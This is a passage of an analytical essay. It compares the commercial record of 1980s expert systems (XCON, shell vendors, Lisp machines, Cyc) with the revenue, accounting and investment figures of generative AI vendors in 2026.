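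The table also shows growth of 19 percent in 1989, when the bust was supposedly under way. Income from small tools fell by 40 percent, but income from mainframe tools doubled, so the bust ruined some sellers while others did well. Encouraged, Cutter Information Corp. announced in January 1990 that the AI winter was over. But the forecasts in its newsletter had been too optimistic before. A year earlier, it had predicted sales of 400 mainframe tools in 1989, and vendors sold about 237.

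### XCON

The best-known savings came from XCON, which its developers first called R1. Customers buying DEC's VAX computers could choose from many components, and some orders combined incompatible parts or lacked essential ones. DEC's technical editors checked each order by hand and wrote assembly instructions, but they could not keep up. After several failed attempts to automate the work with conventional programs, DEC turned to John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon.

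According to McDermott's *The Formative Years*, XCON took a customer's order, worked out which parts to add or replace, and drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components of a typical system fitted together. Many of the decisions were tedious. A person who helped bring XCON into use at DEC recalled, in a comment on Software Memories' *AI memories*, that an order had to include fillers to carry signals through unused slots, or the computer would not work.

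The problem suited a rule-based program because it was complicated but had clear limits. XCON only had to know about DEC's products, and DEC could list them all. McDermott also divided the job into smaller tasks that ran in a fixed order, so the program did not have to search every rule at every step.

DEC received the first version of R1, with about 750 rules, in 1980. Stephen Polit's *R1 And Beyond* describes how DEC's staff corrected it and expanded it to 2,500 rules. By 1984 it was configuring more than 97 percent of VAX sales, and Johnson reports that the share of systems delivered with configuration errors had fallen from 35 percent to 2 percent. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 percent accuracy, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*.

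Middlesex University puts DEC's savings at $25 million a year. A University of Auckland account puts them at around $40 million and attributes that figure to DEC. Neither account includes a calculation, though the Auckland one describes the savings as the cost of getting things wrong.

A rough calculation suggests that savings of this size are possible. XCON processed 80,000 orders in about six years, or some 13,000 a year. If it cut the error rate by 33 percentage points, it prevented about 4,400 faulty deliveries a year. Annual savings of $25 million would then come to about $5,700 per faulty delivery, and $40 million to about $9,100. Those are believable costs for finding a fault in a computer with 90 components, shipping the missing part and sending an engineer to fit it. DEC's orders were growing quickly, so the savings per error would have been smaller in later years.

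It is much harder to know what DEC would have done without the program. Johnson argued that the main gain was that DEC could keep offering customers such a wide choice, which would probably have become impossible without XCON as sales grew. DEC did not cut the number of technicians. Without XCON, it might have hired many more of them, or it might have sold a few standard models and lost some customers. The savings would differ in each case, and Johnson thought companies could estimate such gains only indirectly.

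Maintenance costs also have to be subtracted from the savings. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system, because a program that nobody updates soon becomes obsolete. The DEC group that took over XCON needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, because it knew little about AI and had never used XCON's programming language. DEC later set up a training programme for such staff, with fourteen weeks of classes and then a nine-month apprenticeship. According to Middlesex University, XCON needed expensive rewriting to keep it working, and the Auckland account puts the cost to DEC at "many millions".

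According to the commenter on Software Memories, the work was so slow because new rules would send the program into an endless loop. McDermott would visit DEC, learn some rules from an expert and add them. Someone then spent hours finding and adjusting the rules that caused the loop, only to find another one. Eventually the developers added a kind of clock that forced rules to run in a set order. This worked, but it gave up part of the method's original appeal, which was that the program would choose the right rule by itself.

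XCON almost certainly paid for itself. Its reported yearly savings for DEC equaled between a third and just over half of all expert-system sales in 1985. Hardly any of that money appears in vendor revenue, because university researchers built the program and DEC's employees maintained it.

### Other buyers' savings

Other buyers reported large returns. American Express worked with the software company Inference on a program that helped staff decide whether to approve credit card purchases. Phillips reports that the program's productivity savings alone gave American Express an internal rate of return of 45 to 67 percent, which is like earning that much interest each year on the money it had spent. *Expert systems*, a 1988 Ovum study by Johnson, Hewett and colleagues, describes a fraud detection system that saved the Californian bank Security Pacific $144,000 in potential losses in one weekend.

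These success stories were often told by the buyer or the seller, and some are doubtful. Johnson's 1984 summary valued PROSPECTOR's molybdenum discovery at $100 million, although the deposit proved unprofitable to mine. The former analyst who runs Software Memories heard a United Airlines employee tell a small conference in 1984 that a flight-pricing system was bringing in more than $100 million a year. The analyst assumed this was a slip of the tongue, but others in the audience took it seriously. If the claim was true, this little-known system may have been the most profitable expert system of the decade.

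Few expert systems were working in 1984. Johnson listed more than 180 projects in the United States and Britain, and found that perhaps 20 had reached routine use. Nearly all of those were small and had generally taken one person six months or less to build. XCON was possibly the only large system of its generation that was firmly established.

### DuPont's small systems

The chemical company DuPont had a policy of building small expert systems. Ed Mahler, who ran DuPont's AI programme, said in Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* that the company had 200 systems in use and expected to have 2,000 by 1990. He gave falling costs as the reason, since even sophisticated systems by then ran on personal computers. IBM, which one of its managers called the world leader in applied AI, had 50 at the time.

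Two hundred small systems may have been worth less than one XCON, so the number of systems is a poor guide to how much money they made. But small systems were much less risky, because a company could build one in months and drop it without embarrassment if it didn't help. Johnson and colleagues noted in 1988 that users were turning away from Feigenbaum's view that expert systems had to be big and ambitious to be worthwhile.

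DuPont's approach also brought vendors very little money. VP-Expert, the most popular cheap tool, had a list price of $249, so even a separate copy for each of DuPont's 200 systems would have cost less than $50,000 in total.

### Two-thirds of the Fortune 500

Another common claim is that two-thirds of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, used expert systems in the 1980s. A weaker version also counts companies that were still developing them. Popular accounts usually don't describe the survey behind the claim, but other surveys from the period give some idea of what it could mean.

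The market research firm INPUT (1985) headed one section of a report "AI Market Exploding". Dennis White's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (1989) presented the firm's interviews with 40 people who worked directly with expert systems, many of them in finance. They had put 43 percent of their applications into production and were still developing the other 57 percent. Even the production figure overstated actual use, because White found more testing than full use, and most of the working systems ran on personal computers. When White asked about future plans, the answer was "uncertain".

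Ovum's researchers had a similar experience with banks. They contacted 29 banks, chosen because they were ahead of the rest in this field, and found working expert systems at 19 of them, about two-thirds. Of the 12 banks they studied closely, at least seven had put their systems into operation within the previous year. Before that, systems that companies described as operational had often turned out to be on trial.

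Two-thirds of the Fortune 500 is about 330 companies. Cutter Information Corp. estimated that several hundred medium or large systems and several thousand small ones were working in early 1990, so 330 large companies could well have had at least one system or project. A company would count even if it had only one department testing a 50-rule program. The claim is therefore good evidence that big companies were interested in expert systems, but not that the systems did much of their work.

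### Why empty rule engines were a poor business

Most of the money that investors put into expert-system companies went to sellers of shells. A shell, such as Stanford's EMYCIN, is an inference engine with tools for writing rules but no rules in it. The four leading sellers, which journalists called the "Gang of Four", had raised about $72 million by 1986, nearly as much as all expert-system sales in the previous year.

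| Company | Raised by 1986 | Later results | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teknowledge | $17 million | Lost $10 million on revenue of $14 million in 1988 | Merged with a manufacturing software firm, and closed between 2007 and 2010 |
| IntelliCorp | $29 million | Made almost $1 million on revenue of $22 million in 1989, its last profitable year | Moved to other software, and sold its assets in 2019 |
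| Inference | $15 million | Made all its profit from consulting between 1988 and 1990 | Moved to software for call centres, and sold to another company in 1999 |
| Carnegie Group | $11 million | Had never made a profit by 1989 | Recovered, and sold to the British firm Logica for $35 million in 1998 |

The shell was the cheap part of an expert system to build. Johnson points out that the core of a simple inference engine may be only a few lines of code, so competitors could copy it easily. IntelliCorp charged $60,000 for its shell, KEE, and Teknowledge charged $12,000 for a simpler one called M.1. Then Paperback Software released VP-Expert for $99, according to Phillips. NASA wanted a version of Inference's shell for ordinary computers, so it wrote an imitation and licensed it to industry at a low price. VP-Expert eventually sold some 60,000 copies, many of them to schools, but all the vendors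 of small tools together earned only $6.5 million in 1989.

Customers had to supply the knowledge, which was the expensive part. Teknowledge's standard demonstration was a program that used about 40 rules to recommend a wine to go with a meal. It failed to impress corporate buyers, and Software Memories reports that when the analyst suggested building something more serious, the company said it lacked the resources. If the shell's makers could not easily build a convincing example, a customer's programmers were unlikely to do better. Phillips found that most customers who succeeded with KEE had IntelliCorp's engineers build the system or worked closely with them.

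The vendors therefore did a lot of consulting. A company can sell more copies of its software at almost no extra cost, but to sell more consulting it has to hire more engineers. Venture capitalists had invested in the hope of profits from software. In the last six months of 1985, services made up half of Teknowledge's sales and software only about a quarter. Custom work made up 90 percent of Carnegie Group's revenue in 1986.

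Senator and Phillips both conclude that the companies should have sold finished programs for particular industries. That is probably right about shells, but two companies that did so also failed. Palladian sold a $95,000 program that evaluated companies' investment plans. It raised more than $20 million, but its annual revenue probably never exceeded $3 million. Applied Expert Systems sold a financial planning program mainly to one insurer, Travelers. When changes in tax law led Travelers to drop the business, Applied Expert Systems' revenue fell from $8 million or $9 million to $2 million in a day.

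Some of their problems were common among young companies, such as charging the wrong price or having too few customers. But both had also written their programs in Lisp, for specialised computers that hardly any customers owned.

### Why Lisp machines lost to ordinary workstations

Lisp was the favourite programming language of American AI researchers. Programmers do not have to declare in advance whether an item is a number, a list or a piece of text, because the computer checks while the program runs. This makes it easy to change a half-finished program, but the extra checks made Lisp slow on ordinary computers of the 1980s. Lisp machines did the checking in hardware and had large memories. Symbolics, the leading maker, became the biggest company in AI.

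Buying a Lisp workstation could make sense in 1984. Johnson argued that a $100,000 workstation could raise Lisp programmers' output by 150 percent and pay for itself within a year, even after heavily discounting the claims about their productivity. This depended on ordinary computers staying much slower at the same work.

Ordinary chips did not stay slower than Lisp machines for long. Suppose a Lisp machine starts out five times as fast as ordinary chips, which double in speed every 18 months. If the Lisp machine does not improve, ordinary chips catch up in about three and a half years. If its speed doubles every three years, they catch up in about seven. But its maker has to pay for that research from sales in a small market, while makers of ordinary chips spread the cost over far more customers. Many buyers will also accept a slower machine that costs much less, long before the speeds are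 equal.

Lisp programs were also hard to connect to a company's existing computers, which held its customer records and accounts. The company's programmers wrote in languages such as Cobol and C, and Lisp programmers were scarce and expensive. Teknowledge announced at the end of 1985 that it would move to C, which upset others in the AI industry. It then became clear that customers could develop AI software on Sun Microsystems workstations, without special hardware. By 1987, according to Johnson and colleagues, tools costing $3,000 to $10,000 were bringing in more money than those costing $30,000 to $100,000.

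Symbolics suffered what Johnson and colleagues called a "dramatic reversal of fortunes" in 1987 and 1988. By 1990 it was profitable again but was shifting from hardware to software. Its decline is weak evidence about whether rules were useful, since customers were still buying tools for writing them on other computers. At the start of 1990 Sun claimed that about 5 percent of its revenue came from the AI market.

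### How many systems lasted

The best evidence on whether expert systems stayed in use is T. Grandon Gill's *Early Expert-Systems* (1995), a follow-up study of the first wave of commercial systems. Gill started with a catalogue of commercial applications compiled in 1987, traced an important subset of them by telephone, and gathered detailed information on each. Between 1987 and 1992, most of these systems fell into disuse or their owners abandoned them, while about a third continued to thrive.

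If a third of the systems were left after five years, companies abandoned roughly a fifth of the remaining systems each year. Companies also abandon ordinary software, so a fair judgment would require comparing this with the survival rate of other business programs from 1987. The catalogue probably favoured systems that their owners were proud of, so the survival rate for all expert systems may have been lower. Phillips concluded that companies never used most of the expert systems they built in the 1980s.

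Gill found that failure to meet technical or economic goals did not explain the short lives of many systems. The main reasons appeared to be managerial:

- users did not accept the system
- the company could not keep the people who had developed it
- the change from development to maintenance went badly
- the organisation's priorities shifted

This supports the view that expert systems worked and companies handled them badly. But losing a developer does more harm to some kinds of software than to others. XCON needed constant changes because DEC kept bringing out new products, and each change required someone who knew how the existing rules affected one another. A program that could learn about new products from the catalogue would have survived the departure of its developers more easily. The limits of hand-written rules therefore contributed to some of the failures that Gill classifies as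 managerial.

Two other surveys show that the answer depends heavily on where a researcher looks. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found records of 440 systems in use, and reported that many had cut the time for a task from days to hours or even seconds. It relied on publications, which are more likely to describe successes, and it must have missed most small systems, since DuPont alone claimed 200. *The use of expert systems in business transformation* instead surveyed a range of British organisations. Very few used expert systems, and those that did often used them for routine jobs.

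### Rules inside ordinary software

In 1988 Ovum's researchers predicted that expert systems would be a separate software sector growing by more than 30 percent a year well into the 1990s. They rejected a more pessimistic view, that expert systems would never be a distinct technology and rules would become an optional extra in conventional programming tools. The pessimistic view proved closer to the truth. Senator reports that rule processing became a feature of Oracle and other database systems, and that expert systems also influenced object-oriented programming languages.

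A bank's fraud check shows why it made sense to put rules in a database. One rule might be: IF a customer withdraws more than $500, AND someone used the same card in another country within the past hour, THEN hold the payment. A separate expert system would need someone to type in the facts, or a special link to the bank's records. The bank's database already records both transactions, so it can apply the rule as soon as the second one arrives. The rule no longer imitates a specialist in conversation with a user, and most customers don't know it exists.

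Neuron Data, a later maker of expert-system shells, eventually became part of Fair Isaac, a company best known for credit scores. The call-centre program that rescued Inference, another seller, suggested answers to customers' questions by finding similar past cases. In 1990, Cutter Information Corp. predicted that the phrase "expert systems" would disappear within a year. Some people in the industry told Phillips that once a program succeeded, nobody called it AI any more.

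This history gives some support to people who say that only the business failed, because companies still found it useful to keep rules apart from the rest of a program, where they could read and change them. But this was a limited success, since the rules that survived were mostly simple ones that a company could state for itself. The original ambition was to capture a specialist's judgement, which needed knowledge engineers and constant upkeep.

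The rules that survived inside other software are also hard to value. DEC could at least compare its error rates before and after XCON. When a bank buys a database, it pays one price for storage, security, searching and rules, and nobody records how much of that price, or of the fraud prevented, is due to the rules. From the 1990s onward, revenue from rules is therefore part of the software industry's revenue, and no estimate of the AI market includes it.

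## Generative AI's revenue and adoption compared with the expert-system boom

Sales of generative AI are easier to find than sales of rules inside a bank's database, because the two largest vendors of language models, Anthropic and OpenAI, sell little else. Anthropic also had to publish its accounts in October 2026 in a Form S-1, which American companies must file before first selling shares to the public. It amended the filing in November.

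### Current revenue

Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the quarter that ended in September 2026, up from $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025. But Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that growth was slowing. Revenue rose 144 percent from the first quarter to the second, and 47 percent from the second to the third.

OpenAI is still a private company, so its figures reach the public through investors and leaked documents. Its revenue for the same quarter was $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). OpenAI told investors that its run rate was roughly $50 billion at the end of September. The run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, some 20 percent below the company's own expectations, according to a Wall Street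 Journal report cited by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. The Journal's sources partly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model. OpenAI responded that its run rate from business customers had doubled in the third quarter, but that quarter ended before the stall began.

### How a company works out its run rate

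Companies choose what period of recent sales to use when calculating a run rate. Some use a quarter, some a month and some a single day. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its run rate.

Anthropic calculates its revenue run rate by multiplying the past 28 days' usage fees by 13 and adding one month's subscription fees multiplied by 12. It used this method for its end-of-October figure, according to Ehsan (2026) in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*.

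About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. If that was still true in October, the $81 billion run rate represents roughly $5 billion of usage fees in 28 days and $1.35 billion of subscriptions in a month. An extra $500 million of usage in those four weeks, perhaps from a few large customers rewriting old software, would have added $6.5 billion to the run rate, while holidays lower it by reducing usage.

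| Date | Anthropic's run rate |
|---|---|
| End of 2025 | About $9 billion |
| Early April 2026 | Above $30 billion |
| May 2026 | Above $47 billion |
| End of July 2026 | Above $65 billion |
| End of September 2026 | About $71 billion |
| End of October 2026 | About $81 billion |

Willison (2026) collected the first three figures from Anthropic's announcements. The July figure comes from an unnamed source in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026), and Ehsan calculated the September figure.

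The run rate rose by about 9 percent in August and September together and by 14 percent in October alone, so a single month is a poor guide. Over the three months it rose by about a quarter. A year at that pace would multiply it by 2.4, less than the yearly tripling in You and Bye's calculation. OpenAI's run rate stalled after September. The slowdown is less visible in quarterly revenue because the September quarter had three full months of sales at the higher level, while many customers had only just arrived in the spring quarter. Anthropic warns investors that its run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply.

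### Why the two companies' revenue cannot simply be added

Many customers buy language models through a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which keeps part of the price. Suppose a customer pays $100 this way and the cloud company keeps $25. Anthropic records revenue of $100 and an expense of $25, while OpenAI, on some partner sales, records only the $75 it receives. Both end up with $75, and both methods comply with American accounting rules. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) cites an accounting professor who says the choice depends on which company controls the relationship with the customer and is responsible for delivering the product.

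OpenAI and Anthropic calculate their revenue run rates differently, and the difference is large. In September, several news outlets reported a run rate of $70 billion for OpenAI, which turned out to be an estimate of the figure under Anthropic's method. Under OpenAI's own method it was $50 billion. Adding that to Anthropic's $71 billion gives $121 billion, but this total mixes the two methods. Under Anthropic's method, the combined run rate at the end of September was about $141 billion, and the two companies were almost the same size.

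The choice of method also changes profit margins. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for the quarter was $10.9 billion, or $1.09 per dollar of revenue. If OpenAI's quarterly revenue were also 40 percent higher under Anthropic's method, the same loss would be about 78 cents per dollar.

### Profits and the cost of the next model

Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the September quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. It blamed the price of computing power bought at short notice. The loss also included a non-cash charge of $2 billion for a programme that matches employees' donations. On an adjusted basis, which excludes such charges and staff pay in shares, it made 15 cents per dollar of revenue. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but $21.9 billion of that was an accounting charge linked mainly to the rising value of notes that investors can convert into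 shares.

*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion answering customers' requests, about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, and $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models. A vendor that could keep its customers without building new models would therefore be very profitable.

OpenAI's revenue run rate stopped growing when testers disliked its new model and preferred a rival's, which suggests that competition forces vendors to count much of their research as a cost of staying in business. Expert systems also needed continual spending, since DEC had to keep rewriting XCON as its products changed. DEC paid for that work alone, whereas a language model vendor spreads the cost of updates over all its customers.

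### Who buys generative AI

The number of customers paying Anthropic $100,000 or more rose from over 950 to over 11,900 in the year to September 2026. Its revenue also grew about twelvefold, so revenue divided by the number of large customers stayed near $1.4 million a quarter. The growth came mostly from more companies becoming large buyers, although a few old customers could now be spending far more, which the average would not reveal.

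Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, notes that Anthropic's top five customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is about $8.3 billion, or roughly 30 times what all American sellers of expert-system tools earned in 1989, adjusted for inflation. Anthropic also estimated that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue this year came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies, and it presumably does not want to keep those customers.

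Individuals also use generative AI, whereas few used expert systems. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, while VP-Expert, the cheap expert-system tool, sold about 60,000 copies. Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, so the 800 million figure is better evidence of how easy the product is to use than of what it is worth to them.

Survey estimates of how many businesses use AI vary widely depending on the question asked. Senator cites Stanford University's AI Index, which reports that 78 percent of organisations use AI for at least one function. The US Census Bureau, which regularly surveys American firms of all sizes, found in mid-2025 that about 9 percent had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. The Stanford figure covers any kind of AI in any department, and many respondents worked for large companies.

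Counting firms also gives a different result from counting workers. If a town has a hospital with 3,000 employees and nine shops with three each, and only the hospital uses AI, then 10 percent of the town's employers use it, but they account for 99 percent of its jobs. Neither percentage measures how much of the hospital's work AI does. Similarly, the claim that two-thirds of the Fortune 500 used expert systems doesn't show how much of those companies' work the systems did.

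### The claim that 95 percent of pilots fail

The best-known sceptical statistic comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report by NANDA, a research project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The report stated that 95 percent of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. Senator repeats the more common version, that 95 percent of companies' generative AI pilots are failing.

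The researchers reviewed about 300 publicly announced projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations, and surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences. They found that 60 percent of organisations had considered an AI tool built for a particular task, 20 percent had piloted one, and 5 percent had successfully put one into use. They counted a tool as successful if users or executives had noticed a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit.

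On these numbers, the 95 percent includes the 80 percent of organisations that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, one in four succeeded, so the failure rate for pilots is 75 percent, which is still high but well below 95 percent. General chatbots did far better, with about 50 percent of organisations running a pilot and 40 percent putting one into use.

The evidence is also thin. The conference audiences were not a random sample, and after a few months an executive may not know whether a tool has affected profits. NANDA develops infrastructure for AI agents, and its researchers recommended agents that learn, so they had some interest in concluding that existing tools fall short. They did their research in the first half of 2025, before coding agents became good enough for many firms to rely on.

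Even if the pilot figures are roughly right, they are consistent with generative AI either succeeding or failing. Johnson found in 1984 that about 20 of more than 180 expert-system projects, or about 11 percent, had reached routine use. The expert-system business grew for several more years, then collapsed. Most companies trying a new tool do not yet know where it will help, and pilots are a cheap way to find out.

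### The two booms side by side

American consumer prices have roughly tripled since 1985, and nominal US GDP has grown from about $4.3 trillion to about $32 trillion. The $1 billion that popular histories give for AI in 1985 was 0.023 percent of that year's GDP. But Senator's $1 billion is investment and should be compared with investment today. Phillips's $74 million is the figure to compare with Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue.

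| | Expert systems | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors' yearly revenue in 2026 dollars | About $230 million (1985) | About $108 billion (Anthropic and OpenAI, September 2026 quarter times four) |
| The same revenue as a share of US GDP | 0.002% | 0.3% |
| Yearly investment as a share of US GDP | About 0.02% (1985) | About 0.9% (2024, all AI, worldwide) |
| Growth in vendors' revenue | 19% in 1989, for sellers of tools | Twelvefold at Anthropic and almost threefold at OpenAI in the year to September 2026 |
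| Buyers | Several hundred medium or large systems and several thousand small ones at work in early 1990 | Over 11,900 customers paying Anthropic $100,000 or more, plus many smaller firms and individuals |
| Profit or loss per dollar of revenue | Teknowledge lost 71 cents in 1988, IntelliCorp made 4 cents in 1989 | OpenAI lost $1.09 and Anthropic made 15 cents, both on adjusted measures |
| Special hardware | Lisp machines from small makers | Processors from Nvidia and the cloud companies |
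| Investors with other business ties | Some customers | The main suppliers of computing power |

The revenue total for generative AI mixes the two accounting methods and includes sales abroad. It also leaves out every other vendor, so it is more likely to be too low than too high. The investment figure, which Senator takes from the AI Index, includes takeovers of AI companies, which transfer ownership without funding new development.

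Generative AI is about 200 times as large as expert systems were when measured by vendors' revenue as a share of GDP, and about 40 times as large when measured by investment. Much of the gap between those ratios exists because most spending on expert systems went to the buyers' own staff and never became a vendor's revenue, whereas a bank that wants a language model to check contracts pays Anthropic for every document. Vendor revenue therefore understates the 1980s boom, and the ratio of 40 is probably fairer.

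The table understates the difference in growth, because fast growth is easier from a small base. The fastest growth figure for the 1980s comes from Russell and Norvig's broad count of the AI industry. Their wording is rough, but it fits growth from $3 million in 1980 to $2 billion in 1988, or about 125 percent a year. Anthropic has grown much faster while its sales were already in the billions.

The generative AI boom differs from the expert-system boom mostly in size. Its larger size makes a false alarm less likely, since thousands of large firms are less likely than dozens to be wrong about a technology's value, but a big boom can still end in a bust. OpenAI also loses more per dollar of revenue than Teknowledge did in the year before its merger, although OpenAI has about $130 billion on its balance sheet and Teknowledge had nothing comparable.

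One difference in kind is that a language model comes with knowledge already in it, whereas the buyer of an expert-system shell had to supply the rules. The model's vendor therefore avoids the consulting that held back the shell companies. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic had 5,300 employees and annualized revenue of almost $13 million per employee, which no consulting firm could match.

Customers also pay differently. A company that bought a $60,000 shell in 1986 had paid in full, whether or not anyone still used it in 1988. Anthropic's usage fees stop when the customer stops using the model, so its revenue is much better evidence that somebody finds the product useful now, but it can also disappear faster.

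The same generative AI model can serve buyers as different as programmers, accountants and students, while a program that configures VAX computers has one possible customer. This difference matters most when judging by generality, but revenue alone doesn't show it.

### Lisp machines and today's chips

Lisp machines lost their market because a far larger market paid for the research that quickly improved ordinary chips. Senator points out that the specialised machines of the 1980s were few and went mainly to research laboratories. Today's AI chips come from some of the world's best-funded companies, above all Nvidia, and work with the rest of a data centre's equipment. Nvidia has the large market that Symbolics, a Lisp machine maker, lacked, so ordinary processors are unlikely to overtake its chips in the same way.

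Rival AI chips could still displace Nvidia's, and Anthropic has committed to using up to five gigawatts of one competitor, Amazon's Trainium. If such chips took over, Nvidia could suffer as Symbolics did when customers moved to Sun workstations, while AI users would pay less and carry on. A hardware maker's fall is therefore weak evidence about whether its customers still want the software.

Falling software prices are a closer parallel, since cheap shells undercut expensive ones in the 1980s. In 2026 OpenAI cut prices aggressively, and Amazon released an open model, Ergo, which other companies can run themselves. Anthropic estimated that lower prices and discounts cost it about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters. Its revenue nevertheless rose by $5.4 billion because customers used much more. By contrast, the income of companies selling small expert-system tools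 fell by 40 percent in 1989.

The 1987 collapse offers no precedent for the spending commitments that AI vendors have made to their suppliers. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases total $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, and it expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The spending through 2030 averages more than $105 billion a year, while annual revenue at the pace of the September quarter would be $68 billion. OpenAI has reportedly committed about $750 billion by the end of the decade, according to 박's *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (2026), which cites the Journal's article.

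Anthropic's customers have promised much less in return. Many of its contracts let them cut usage or leave with little or no notice, and in June 2026 the company had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly," it told investors. It has begun offering discounts to businesses that commit to a minimum spend over several years.

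If Anthropic's revenue levelled off at $100 billion a year, about three times its rate in the first half of 2026, the company would have trouble paying for the computing it has ordered, even though customers would be getting as much use from its models as ever. The companies that sold expert-system shells could lose only what investors had already given them, about $72 million for the four leaders. If an AI company failed in 2028, a forecaster would need to know whether its customers had left or had only stopped increasing their spending.

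### Investors who are also suppliers

Amazon and Alphabet both sell computing power to Anthropic and own large stakes in it. In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic says that the holders of a class of non-voting shares are primarily "strategic business partners".

Under such arrangements, an investor's money can return to it as revenue. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, and the developer spends $8 billion of it renting the cloud company's computers, the cloud company reports $8 billion in new sales before any AI user has paid anything. If other investors then value the developer more highly, the cloud company also reports a gain on its stake. Amazon's profit for the second quarter of 2026 included a pre-tax gain of $53.4 billion, mostly from its stake in Anthropic. Amazon does not disclose how much of its cloud revenue comes from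 Anthropic, so outsiders cannot tell how much of that demand would exist without the investment.

Circular financing inflates the cloud companies' sales more than Anthropic's. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through cloud marketplaces, but the buyers there are mostly other businesses that want to use its models. The model vendors' revenue is therefore better evidence of AI's commercial success than the growth of cloud computing or chip sales. Cheap capital still helps the vendors indirectly by letting them charge less.

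This happened on a smaller scale in the 1980s, with customers investing in their vendors. General Motors used Teknowledge's services and bought a stake in the company in 1984. A customer that owns part of its vendor has a reason to keep buying, so its purchases are weaker evidence that the product is useful.

Ordinary investors are now investing in generative AI too. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on November 19, 2026, raising about $81 billion. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) puts its closing market value that day at roughly $1.75 trillion, about 26 times its annualized revenue for the September quarter. Buyers at that price are betting on growth, so a disappointing year could wipe out a great deal of wealth even if sales held steady.

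### Three ways a boom can end

Senator describes three possible endings for a boom. In disillusionment, people find out that their expectations were unrealistic. Research money dries up, companies shut down their pilots, and researchers describe their work without using the term AI. In realism, the boom slowly deflates to a stable level. People understand what the technology can and cannot do, and they use it as one component of larger systems. In explosion, the expectations were justified and the technology transforms the world, as the internet did, with some growing pains, after the hype of the late 1990s.

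Senator classifies expert systems as a case of disillusionment, calls realism the best outcome, and thinks it is "not inconceivable" that language models will end in explosion. The paper dates from shortly after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, so it does not cover the revenue or mathematical results of 2026.

One technology can go through more than one of the three endings. Companies that sold expert-system shells met with disillusionment, while the rules that moved into databases and credit-scoring software came much closer to realism. Internet shares crashed in 2000, and the internet's explosion came afterward. A crash in AI shares would therefore leave all three endings possible for the technology itself.

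Usage is a better guide than share prices to which scenario is unfolding. Under disillusionment, customers would cut back across all vendors, and Anthropic's run rate would begin to fall within weeks because it charges mostly by usage. Under realism, usage would hold steady or grow slowly while prices fell. Under explosion, total spending would keep rising as models took on kinds of work they could not do before.

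OpenAI's flat run rate in the autumn fits none of these on its own. In October, Anthropic's run rate rose by $10 billion while OpenAI's did not grow, and Google and Amazon both released well-received models soon afterward. OpenAI's accounts look the same whether a customer switches to a rival or gives up on AI. Telling the two apart requires sales figures from all the large vendors, calculated by the same method. OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public in 2027, and it would then have to publish accounts that outsiders could compare with Anthropic's.

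## Whether commercial success is evidence of general competence

Comparable accounts from every vendor would show how much customers spend on AI, but not whether the systems they buy can do many kinds of work. Revenue is evidence of that only if general systems earn more than narrow ones, or earn it differently. Four cases in which commercial success and generality did not match help test this. Because all four are mismatches, they are not a representative sample, and they can show how revenue fails to track generality but not how often.

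### Cyc

Doug Lenat began Cyc in 1984 at MCC, a Texas research consortium that American computer companies funded jointly. The year before, he had asked some well-known colleagues how many rules common sense would take. Allen Newell based his estimate on the time people need to commit concepts to memory, Marvin Minsky on the number of words in a dictionary, and Alan Kay on encyclopedia articles. They all arrived at about a million rules, which Lenat thought his team could write in less than ten years. He told the story in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), the transcript of a meeting of expert-system pioneers.

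By 2018, Cyc had about 25 million rules and had cost about $200 million. An account on neonvagabond.xyz puts the labour at 2,000 person-years. Cyc had 25 times as many rules as Lenat's colleagues had thought necessary, but it still could not read books and learn the rest unaided. At the 2018 meeting, Lenat said it would reach that point in less than five years, but it had not done so when he died in August 2023.

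Cyc did bring in enough money to keep going, though. MCC's member companies put in $40 million to $50 million over the first decade. Lenat then spun the project off as a company, Cycorp, which brought in about $150 million over the next 24 years, or roughly $6 million a year. From 1996 until about 2011 most of the money came from US defence and intelligence agencies, and after that from large companies. Lenat avoided outside investors and chose contracts that would also advance the research, since he saw applied work as a way to fund the real project.

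Cycorp's customers were buying something more ordinary than general intelligence. Corporate customers mostly wanted "semantic maps" to help them find information across several databases, according to MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp*. At the 2018 South by Southwest festival in Austin, the consulting firm Accenture used Cyc to recommend which of about 700 events a guest should attend. Cycorp's income showed that Lenat was good at finding such work, but it would probably have been much the same whether Cyc was five or fifty years from reading on its own.

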